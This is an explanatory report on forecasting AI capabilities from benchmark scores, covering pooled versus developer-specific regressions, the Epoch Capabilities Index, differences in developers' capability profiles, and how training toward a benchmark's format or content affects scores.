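# Developer-Specific Training Targets and Cross-Developer Forecasts of AI Capabilities

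## How are AI capabilities forecast from many developers' models?

A forecast of AI capabilities estimates when AI models will reach some level of skill at a task. Forecasters commonly fit a curve to existing models' scores on a test and extend it into the future. A single developer (the organisation that trains a model, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek) has usually released only a few models with scores on a given test, so forecasters fit one curve to many developers' models. But a single curve doesn't account for differences in training targets, the abilities or metrics that a developer deliberately trains its models to improve, which its competitors may not share.

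In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) estimated when an AI model would solve 90% of Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions in which the contestant must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden string of text. They chose 90% as an arbitrary marker of strong performance. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) the same simple tools: a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. The best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, solved 20% of the tasks. From data like these, they forecast that a model would reach 90% in June 2027 with the simple tools. With the better prompts and tools that people build to get the most out of a model, they forecast December 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

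Models reached that level no later than the first month of that interval. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks the company ran, in all ten attempts at each. Reaching the level early in one case is weak evidence about the forecasting method, because a forecast can be too late for several reasons. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast left out one of these, the growing use of extra computation while a model works on its answer.

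### The horizontal axis

Forecasters plot models' test scores against another variable, usually release date, training compute or an index of general capability.

Release date is public for almost every model, and a forecast based on it directly estimates when a capability will arrive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) drew a straight line through models' results on an index of hacking tests, plotted by release date. Release date predicts skill only as a proxy for better algorithms and larger training runs, both of which have come with time. It also cannot distinguish a large model from a small one released on the same day. Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, and in Pimpale and colleagues' tests they solved 2.5%, 5% and 7.5% of Cybench, from smallest to largest. Models like these, which share a developer and a training recipe and differ mainly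 in size, form a model family, and one developer may have several families.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, does tell those three apart. Within a family the relationship is simple enough to write down. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, modelled it as

capability = k × log(compute) + b,

where k is the gain in capability from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k inside three Llama families, where the recipe stayed the same, and then asked how fast b had risen among the best models. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, though the range across the three families ran from no fall at all to fiftyfold. The same position on the compute axis therefore stands for different levels of capability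 in different years. A more practical obstacle is that developers have mostly stopped publishing the figure. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, many entries for training compute are blank or are estimates, and the estimates for some models come from their benchmark scores. To predict scores from those would be partly circular.

The remaining choice is an index that summarizes many results as one number per model. Pimpale and colleagues tried the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They also tried the first principal component of a table of test scores, which is the weighted combination of tests that captures most of the variation between models. They compared both indexes with compute and release date by fitting curves to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones on six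 tests. On a scale where a perfect score is 1, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.068 for the principal component, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date.

An index predicted scores about twice as well as the date did. But an index contains no dates, so a forecaster must first project it forward in time and then convert the projected value into a test score. For the best models of each period, this two-step method was still more accurate than predicting scores directly from the date, with errors of 0.082 and 0.095 for the two indices against 0.125. Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their Cybench forecast because nearly every leading public model had an Elo rating.

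### S-curves and logits

A straight line is a poor description of test scores, because sooner or later it passes 100%. Ho and colleagues reasoned that a score should rise roughly in line with capability while a test is neither too easy nor too hard, and should flatten towards 0% or 100% outside that range. The sigmoid function has this shape:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

It gives 0.5 at z = 0 and approaches 0 as z falls and 1 as z rises, without reaching either. Scores on real tests can have other limits, because random guessing scores about 25% on four-option questions and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Forecasters therefore often rescale the scores before fitting the curve.

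Working with a curve becomes easier after a change of units. The logit of a score p is

y = ln(p / (1 − p)),

the logarithm of the odds of success. A score of 50% has odds of 1 to 1 and a logit of 0. A score of 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of 2.20, and 99% has odds of 99 to 1 and a logit of 4.60. On this scale the climb from 90% to 99% is slightly longer than the climb from 50% to 90%, although it covers nine percentage points and not forty. The logit undoes the sigmoid, which means that an S-curve in scores is a straight line in logits:

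y = a + b·x.

Here x is the model's position on the horizontal axis, b is the slope, and a is the intercept, which sets how high the line sits.

Logits also show how far a forecast extends beyond its data. The models that Pimpale and colleagues ran with simple tools, and for which they had Elo ratings, scored between 2.5% and 20% on Cybench, or −3.66 to −1.39 in logits. The 90% mark is at 2.20, so their data covered about 2.3 logits and their line had to extend another 3.6 to reach it. Scores near the bottom of an S-curve give little information about where its steep part begins, and Ho and colleagues suspected that this led their own fit to overstate the difficulty of the newest tests. Such an error would make a forecast date too late, regardless of who trained the models.

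### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that grew out of the Rosetta Stone paper. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the score to expect from model m on benchmark b is

expected score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's capability, or ECI, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty in the same units. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. For a model with an ECI of 150, the formula gives σ(0.08 × 4.6), or 59%, on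 WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6), or 72%, on ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Nobody observes capability, difficulty or slope directly, so the method searches for the values that together best reproduce all the scores in the data. The Rosetta Stone paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare models that share no benchmark because some models have scores on more than one. In the data for Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, for example, the original GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, and 1% on a mock mathematics competition. Because the method gives each model a single capability value, it must place the difficulties of these two benchmarks far apart. It can then compare a weak model tested only on the arithmetic problems with a strong one tested only on the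 competition.

The fit determines only the relative positions of models and benchmarks. Predicted scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by ten points, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes shrink to match. Epoch AI therefore fixes two models' scores by convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between them. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index because, as explained above, scores closer to 0% or 100% provide little information.

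The index is calculated only from benchmark scores. Its inputs include no dates, compute or developer names, so a forecaster can study how it relates to any of these without having assumed a relationship in advance. It also compresses a model's capabilities into a single number, which Ho and colleagues chose for simplicity while acknowledging that it cannot be strictly accurate. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive a low ECI despite being very capable within their domain. For example, the general index contains almost no hacking tests, so a model that is exceptional at hacking and ordinary elsewhere would have an ordinary ECI. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* notes this gap in explaining why the group built a separate version for hacking. A developer can also get a higher ECI than its models' capabilities justify by optimising for the benchmarks in the index.

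### One line for every developer

With x as a model's ECI and y as the logit of its score on one particular ability, the usual forecasting curve is

y = a + b·x + e.

This is a pooled regression, which fits one curve to all developers' models and has no term for the developer. The last term, e, is the residual, the gap between a model's actual score and the score the curve predicts. If the curve predicts 72% and the model scores 80%, the residual is 8 percentage points, or about 0.4 in logits.

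To turn this into a date, the forecaster also needs to know how x will grow, and usually estimates this from a frontier trend, the curve through the models that were the best from any developer when released. Epoch AI goes through releases in date order and keeps each model that beats all earlier ones. In one analysis, 17 of 149 models qualified. A line through the qualifying models gives the expected ECI of the best model at a future date, and the pooled regression converts that ECI into a score on the ability in question.

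The two steps can use different sets of models. Pimpale and colleagues used only frontier models for the trend over time but every available model for the conversion to a score, because they expected frontier models to have "the same relationship between the underlying capability and benchmark score" as the rest. There was also a practical reason to use every model. Their published table has both an Elo rating and a Cybench score for 13 models, of which OpenAI trained five, Anthropic four, Meta three and Alibaba one. A separate line can't be fitted to Alibaba's single model, and one fitted to Meta's three would be barely more reliable.

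What pooling assumes becomes visible when each developer l gets a line of its own:

y = a_l + b_l·x + e.

The pooled regression is the special case in which all the a_l are equal and all the b_l are equal.

If two developers have equal slopes and equal intercepts, their models should get the same score on the particular ability when they have the same general capability. For example, on a hypothetical test, most developers' models might score 50% at an ECI of 145 and gain 0.1 logits with each further point, reaching 90% at an ECI of 167. If one developer's intercept were 1 logit higher, its models would score 73% at 145 and reach 90% at 157, ten points sooner. If that developer's ECI rose at the pace of the recent frontier, about 15 points a year, its models would reach 90% about eight months earlier than the common intercept would predict.

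If the slopes are equal, each extra point of general capability raises every developer's test score by the same amount in logits. Suppose instead that another developer's models also score 50% at 145 but gain 0.15 logits per point. They score 82% at 155, compared with 73% for the others, and reach 90% at about 160. A higher intercept gives a developer a constant lead, which is visible in its released models. With a steeper slope, the lead grows with capability, so it may be barely visible in the models available when the forecaster fits the curve.

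## How much do developers' capability profiles differ?

A model's capability profile is the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses relative to its general level. Profiles differ between developers, so a pooled regression that ignores who made each model may lose some accuracy. In the best recent data, the differences are equivalent to a few months of progress, which is small compared with what the models have in common.

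### What models have in common

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI took 15 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common, and calculated a rank correlation for each pair, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. Epoch AI then sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (One sentence of the write-up swaps these two figures, but the rest of it and the newsletter version, *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, give 0.79 for the same category.) A model's rank on a mathematics test is nearly as good a guide to its rank on a coding test as its rank on another coding test would be.

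Part of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, since a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model on almost any test. Epoch AI's data on time horizons, a measure of how long a task a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, so nearly every other benchmark correlates well with them. The data for Fiction.liveBench cover only models from December 2024 onwards, which leaves more room for disagreement. A forecaster can learn little from a correlation across six years about whether two rival models from the same month have the same profile.

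Principal component analysis estimates more directly how much the benchmarks share. Its first component, the kind of index that Pimpale and colleagues used, is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which followed the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, the first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive, and the largest were close together. The weights ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Because a better score on any benchmark raises this component, Epoch AI interprets it as general capability.

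Other data give a different share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a related method, to 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark was closely tied to it, with a loading above 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an older analysis of only 29 models, which found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. These were still correlated. The correlation between comprehension and reasoning was 0.51, and between comprehension and language modelling it was 0.43. The apparent size of the general factor depends on which tests are included. The ten popular benchmarks probably overlap more than those in Epoch AI's collection, which also had models operate desktop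 computers, watch videos and build factories in a game.

### "Claudiness"

The first component explains half the variance, which is a lot for one number. Most of the rest is noise. Epoch AI checked this by running the same analysis on random data of the same shape and comparing the sizes of the components. The second component was borderline significant, and the later ones were no larger than noise would produce.

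The benchmarks with the largest weights in the second component were these:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated software company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
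| VPCT | Predicting how objects in a picture will move | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model with a high value on this component does better than its general level would predict on agentic tasks, which take many steps and involve tools, and worse than predicted on vision and very hard mathematics. The pattern had no name until one of the author's colleagues looked at it and said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's: both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest were all OpenAI's: GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, two versions of GPT-4o and o4-mini.

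The analysis didn't use developer names, so the method didn't force models from the same developer together. General capability doesn't explain the grouping either, since GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 were both among the five lowest despite ECI scores of 127 and 150 (Barry, 2026, *The ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points per year*).

Missing scores are another reason for caution, besides the borderline significance. Most models have no score on many of the benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five models with the most similar results. If a Claude model's five closest matches are mostly other Claude models, this method makes them look more alike than they are. The pattern is also old. The newest Claude model in the top five came out in May 2025, and the index has grown from 39 benchmarks to 59 since the analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

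Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the residuals. Their single capability number accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40, but it predicted some benchmarks badly. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real faults in open-source software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues called this weak evidence that Anthropic had optimised more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. It's weak partly because they chose these two benchmarks for being badly predicted.

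### Two explanations of the general factor

A dominant first component has at least two possible explanations, which Epoch AI's article on Claudiness calls "deep" and "contingent". Under the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so all a developer can do is raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. Under the contingent explanation, a model's abilities are independent and improving each takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work.

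AI has at times looked narrow and at times general. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text were beating specialised systems at many language tasks.

Both explanations fit most existing benchmark scores, but they predict different results on a test of something that no developer has trained for. Scores on such a test should correlate strongly with the general factor if the deep explanation is right, and poorly if the contingent one is. Epoch AI suggested running this experiment but pointed out two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for it. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the top models do badly on them, so the well-known ones are a biased sample.

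The explanations also imply different futures. If the contingent explanation is right, developers have to pay for every gain on every benchmark, and broad progress will continue only while they can afford it. If the deep explanation is right, an ability will improve along with the rest even if no developer cares about it.

Epoch AI took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent side, since Anthropic had focused on agentic coding and its models had not turned out exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considered developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though also ambiguous, because training on such data might improve many of a model's other abilities too.

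In the deep world, a pooled regression is safe, because knowing the developer doesn't improve the forecast once the general level of capability is known. In the contingent world, it works for abilities on which developers spend similar effort, but goes wrong for an ability that one developer pursues and the others neglect. Past correlations among popular benchmarks can't show which world we are in, because those benchmarks measure abilities that every developer works on.

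### Profiles measured in ECI points

The second principal component has no natural unit, but Epoch AI has since built a measure that does, the domain-specific ECI. Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then finds the capability value that best fits a model's scores on one domain's benchmarks alone. The result is on the same scale as the general index. A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as expected for a general ECI of 160, and less well at other things. A model gets a domain score only if it has results between 5% and 95% on at least two of the domain's benchmarks.

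If a model's general ECI predicts a score of 50% on a benchmark, a domain-specific ECI 3 points higher raises the prediction by an amount that depends on how quickly scores rise with ECI. The prediction becomes 65% if they rise as quickly as on ARC-AGI, but only 56% if they rise as slowly as on WeirdML.

The measure is relative in two ways. First, Epoch AI scales every domain to advance at the same overall pace as the general index, so the numbers can show whether one developer's models are moving ahead of or behind the others in a domain, but not whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at coding. Second, the general ECI includes the mathematics and software benchmarks, along with others, so a model that is above its general level in one domain must be below it somewhere else. A model's strengths and weaknesses are therefore not fully independent findings.

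Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) used this measure to compare Claude models' scores in these two subjects with their general ECI. Across most generations, their software engineering score (SWE-ECI) was above their general ECI and their mathematics score (Math-ECI) was below it. The latest models still had the lead in software engineering, but the shortfall in mathematics seemed to be shrinking. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had a Math-ECI within 1 point of their general ECI, while earlier models had larger gaps.

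A one-point difference is too small to distinguish from zero. In Barry's data, the 90% interval for the general ECI runs from 153.3 to 156.6 for Opus 4.6 and from 154.1 to 157.7 for Opus 4.7. A Math-ECI draws on fewer benchmarks, so its interval is presumably wider. The May figures support the conclusion that the two models, unlike their predecessors, had no clear weakness in mathematics.

A forecaster who assumed in late 2025 that Anthropic's models would stay weak at mathematics would have been wrong within about six months. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in early 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 88% on the second version of that tier, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

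OpenAI was ahead in mathematics again by September. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a general ECI of 166, the highest of any model, with a record Math-ECI of 170 and an SWE-ECI of 164. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a general ECI of 164 and an SWE-ECI of 167, which put it 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra in general and 3 points ahead in software engineering. A pooled regression that predicted SWE-ECI from general ECI would have ranked the two models in the wrong order and been off by about 5 points on the gap between them. Barry estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024. At that pace, 5 points is a little over four months of progress.

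These gaps are comparable to the uncertainty in the index, since the 90% intervals for models near this level extend about 3 points either way. One comparison between two models would therefore prove little. The lead in software engineering is more convincing because it appears in most generations of Claude. The exact values may also have since changed, because Epoch AI switched the general index to a Bayesian model in November 2026 (Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

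Two other groups tested Astra models, with mixed results. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall, but they still judged it bad at software engineering. However, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra in the lead on Terminal-Bench v4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, where much of software engineering happens. Whether OpenAI trails in software engineering therefore depends somewhat on which tests a forecaster counts as measuring it.

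### A separate line for each developer

The ECI comparisons concern differences in level, which correspond to the intercepts a_l. They leave open whether developers also have different slopes. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, tried to estimate both, using two scores for each of 34 models from ten developers, released between June 2024 and March 2026. One was SWE-bench Verified, for coding, and the other was GPQA Diamond, for science. The pooled regression, in percentages rather than logits, was

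GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4,

with a correlation of 0.72. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, for which the line predicts 87.9% on GPQA Diamond. It scored 91.3%, so its residual is about +3.4 percentage points.

The horizontal axis here is a second ability and not an index of general capability. A negative residual can therefore mean that a model is weak at science or that it is strong at coding. Only four developers had enough models for a comparison:

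| Developer | Entries | Mean residual (points) | Slope | Average error when left out (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | +5.5 | 1.15 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI | 10 | +3.1 | 0.55 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | +1.9 | 0.23 | 10.6 |
| Anthropic | 8 | −6.9 | 0.97 | 12.4 |

Amin calculated the mean residuals from a core group of these entries, leaving out older models and duplicates. The slopes for OpenAI and Anthropic come from lines fitted to Amin's published scores. For the last column, Amin predicted each developer's GPQA scores with a regression fitted to all the other developers' models. The errors averaged 9.2 points and were largest for Anthropic, whose models are furthest from the common line, as one would expect if its profile is different.

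Anthropic's models differ widely from their average. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are close to the line, with residuals of −0.9 and +3.5, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, smaller models from the same two generations, are at −13.0 and −13.1. The average gap between these pairs is larger than the 12.4 points between Anthropic's average and Google's. A developer term would therefore make predictions for the Opus models less accurate. A forecaster would do better to treat Anthropic's larger and smaller models as separate groups.

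Test conditions could account for some of this. Developers reported most of the scores themselves, in documents published with their models, and they don't all test in the same way. Amin's data include GPT-5.4 at two settings for how much computation it uses while answering. Its residual was −1.8 at the standard setting and +6.0 at the highest. If one developer reports scores at a high setting and another at a standard one, the two will seem to have different profiles even if their models are equally good at science.

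Amin also checked the regression against five models from April 2026 that were not used to fit it. All five fell within the 95% prediction interval, but the interval extends 16.2 points in each direction, so almost any strong model would have done so. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, the interval runs from about 72% to 104%.

Models have improved at both coding and science since 2024, and any two scores that rise over time will be correlated, so the correlation of 0.72 does not show that training a model to code makes it better at science. Narrowing the period gives a rough idea of how much this shared rise matters. Among the 17 entries in Amin's table for models released between late September 2025 and March 2026, the correlation is about 0.45. Some of that drop would be expected anyway, because the SWE-bench scores in this group span less than 8 points and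 random error matters more in a narrow range.

The slopes are much less reliable than the average residuals. Amin reported that they vary fivefold, from 0.23 for DeepSeek to 1.15 for Google, and cautioned that they came from short release histories. Google's steep slope depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. It is the weakest of Google's five models at coding, and its GPQA Diamond score of 65.2% is 12 points below the common line, so it pulls down the left-hand end of Google's line. Without it, Google's slope is 0.57, close to the pooled slope of 0.513.

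DeepSeek's shallow slope appears to be affected by a data error in the scores of its first two models, V2.5 and V3. Amin's residuals for DeepSeek fell from +11.2 for V2.5 to +8.0 for V3, +2.2 for R1 and −4.7 for V3.2. Amin interpreted this swing of 15.9 points as a lasting turn from science towards coding, although V4 Pro was back at +2.3 in April 2026. Amin's table gives V2.5 66.2% and V3 75.9% on GPQA Diamond, which would make V3 better at science than R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 gives 41.3% and 59.1%. Amin's figures match the two models' scores on a different test in that report, MMLU-Pro.

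With DeepSeek's figures and the same line, the residuals become −13.7, −8.8, +2.2 and −4.7. The swing towards coding disappears, and over the first three releases the models move towards science instead. DeepSeek's slope rises from 0.23 to 0.67, which is steeper than Google's slope when Gemini 2.0 Flash is excluded. Other entries in the table may have similar faults. For example, Llama 4 Maverick has a higher GPQA score there than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Barry puts Maverick at least ten ECI points lower.

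The evidence that developers differ in level is fairly good, at least for Anthropic's lead in software engineering, which appears in several sets of benchmarks. The evidence that they differ in slope comes from only a handful of models per developer, and for Google and DeepSeek it disappears if one or two data points change.

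## What does training toward a target do to a benchmark score?

Claude models score higher on software engineering benchmarks than their general capability level predicts. They may be better at software engineering or only at the benchmarks. Forecasters need to know which, because they use benchmark scores to estimate what a model can do in real work.

### Four causes of a higher score

A model may beat its predecessor on a coding benchmark because its general ability has improved. In that case, its other scores should rise too, and a curve fitted to general capability already predicts the gain. The model may instead have improved specifically at coding. Programmers who use it will benefit, but the gain is no reason to expect the same model to be better at mathematics, or other developers' models to be better at coding.

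Another cause is familiarity with the test's format, such as answering with the letter of one of four options. A model unfamiliar with the format scores below its real ability, so practice can make the score more accurate. Once the model can handle the format easily, further practice with it adds nothing. A forecaster who mistook this one-time gain for growing ability would overestimate the pace of future progress.

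Finally, test questions may have leaked into the training data. If so, the score overstates how well the model handles new questions, and the gain disappears in real work. *FineVision* (2025) measured this effect for models that read both images and text. The existing training sets it examined shared 2% to 3% of their images with common benchmarks, and models retrained without those images scored 2.7 to 3.7 percentage points lower.

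Researchers can search training data for leaked test items, but the search won't show how familiar a model is with the benchmark's style of task. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. New tasks written in a benchmark's style could pass such a check and still prepare a model for the benchmark. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) also distinguishes training data that exercises the tested capability from data that contains the test items.

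### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied training that uses knowledge about a test without any leak of its questions. They consider this practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it distorts comparisons between models.

They took 56 base models, which are trained to predict text and not yet adapted for chat, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The two main benchmarks were GSM8K, the arithmetic problems mentioned earlier, and MMLU, a set of four-option questions on school and university subjects. They divided the models at November 2023 because that is about when developers began reporting pretraining (the main stage of training, on huge amounts of text) that resembles the tests. For example, Alibaba put instruction data into Qwen's pretraining, and Google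 and Meta chose the pretraining mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 through trials on benchmarks.

To compare newer and older models at equal compute, they fitted the regression

A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε.

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Below the threshold c_e, models can only guess, and above it accuracy rises with slope α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older ones with the same compute. The last term, ε, is noise. The term θN gives each period its own intercept, in the same way that a model could give each developer its own intercept.

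Newer models led older ones by an estimated 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model, training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards the gap was about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had gained a lot from the extra training and the newer ones little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

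In a control experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately created a similar gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task data. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. After both groups received the same further training, the difference shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

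The third test changed the form of the questions. ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally use a fill-in form, in which the model isn't shown a list of options and its answer is the option it rates as the most likely continuation. Newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark in this form. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Leaked questions would have helped in both forms. Changing MMLU from lettered options to the fill-in form cut the newer models' lead to 0.8 points, so they had become better at multiple choice without clearly knowing more.

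The result also holds for comparisons between model families. Before the common fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models scored higher for their compute than Meta's Llama 2, and the older Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend. The fine-tuning changed a model's MMLU rank by 4.8 places on average, and by as many as 16.

Five newer benchmarks gave weaker results. All the gaps shrank, but two of them remained statistically significant:

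| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before fine-tuning (points) | Size of gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, ten-option MMLU) | 3.6 | 2.4 (significant) |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics problems) | 1.6 | 1.3 (significant) |

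Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that their training data didn't match the last two benchmarks well enough. The data consisted mostly of four-option questions, for instance, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. When they cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

The evidence that newer models owed their lead to familiarity with the test format is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. On MMLU, changing the format removed the lead without any training. On GSM8K, the lead disappeared only after fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems, which may well teach a model some mathematics. If so, equal scores afterwards would mean that the older models had caught up in a real ability, and that the newer models' lead had been real too. Training on the test task can therefore produce both familiarity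 with the format and real gains in the targeted ability, so a forecaster can't treat the whole score gain as inflation.

### Later tests of the result

One of the 56 models is from 2021, and the rest date from October 2022 to June 2024, before developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two papers from 2026 extend the work.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. For the two mathematics benchmarks, the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.84. After fine-tuning, the first principal component accounted for 86% of the variance in scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other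 components in scores without this fine-tuning may reflect how much each model had been trained on particular tasks.

This supports the deep explanation of the general factor, according to which a model's abilities mostly rise together. But the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and nearly all the benchmarks were multiple-choice or similar. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment in full on OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models because the companies don't release the weights. Scores after equal preparation also estimate what a model could do after training, while a forecast of released models' scores has to account for the training they actually received.

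Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested models that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the reported results, variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by an average of 27 points. The gap nearly vanished after Wang and Heckel gave every model the same short preparation. They trained each model first on a single question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, rewarding responses that matched the majority of the model's attempts. In a check on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, models did about as well on questions held back from this preparation as on those used in it, so they hadn't simply memorised the questions.

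One kind of variant, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead after the preparation. It was made by training the base model on the output of DeepSeek's much stronger R1. Wang and Heckel concluded that learning from a strong model can add reasoning ability that familiarity doesn't explain. They also found that the choice of training data can itself affect a comparison made with the earlier method of equal fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from different sources, its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

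### How developers target abilities now

Developers can choose pretraining text with a benchmark in mind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes training a simple classifier to recognise documents similar to benchmark examples, then keeping the best-matching 10% of the text. But much of the targeting now happens after pretraining, through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

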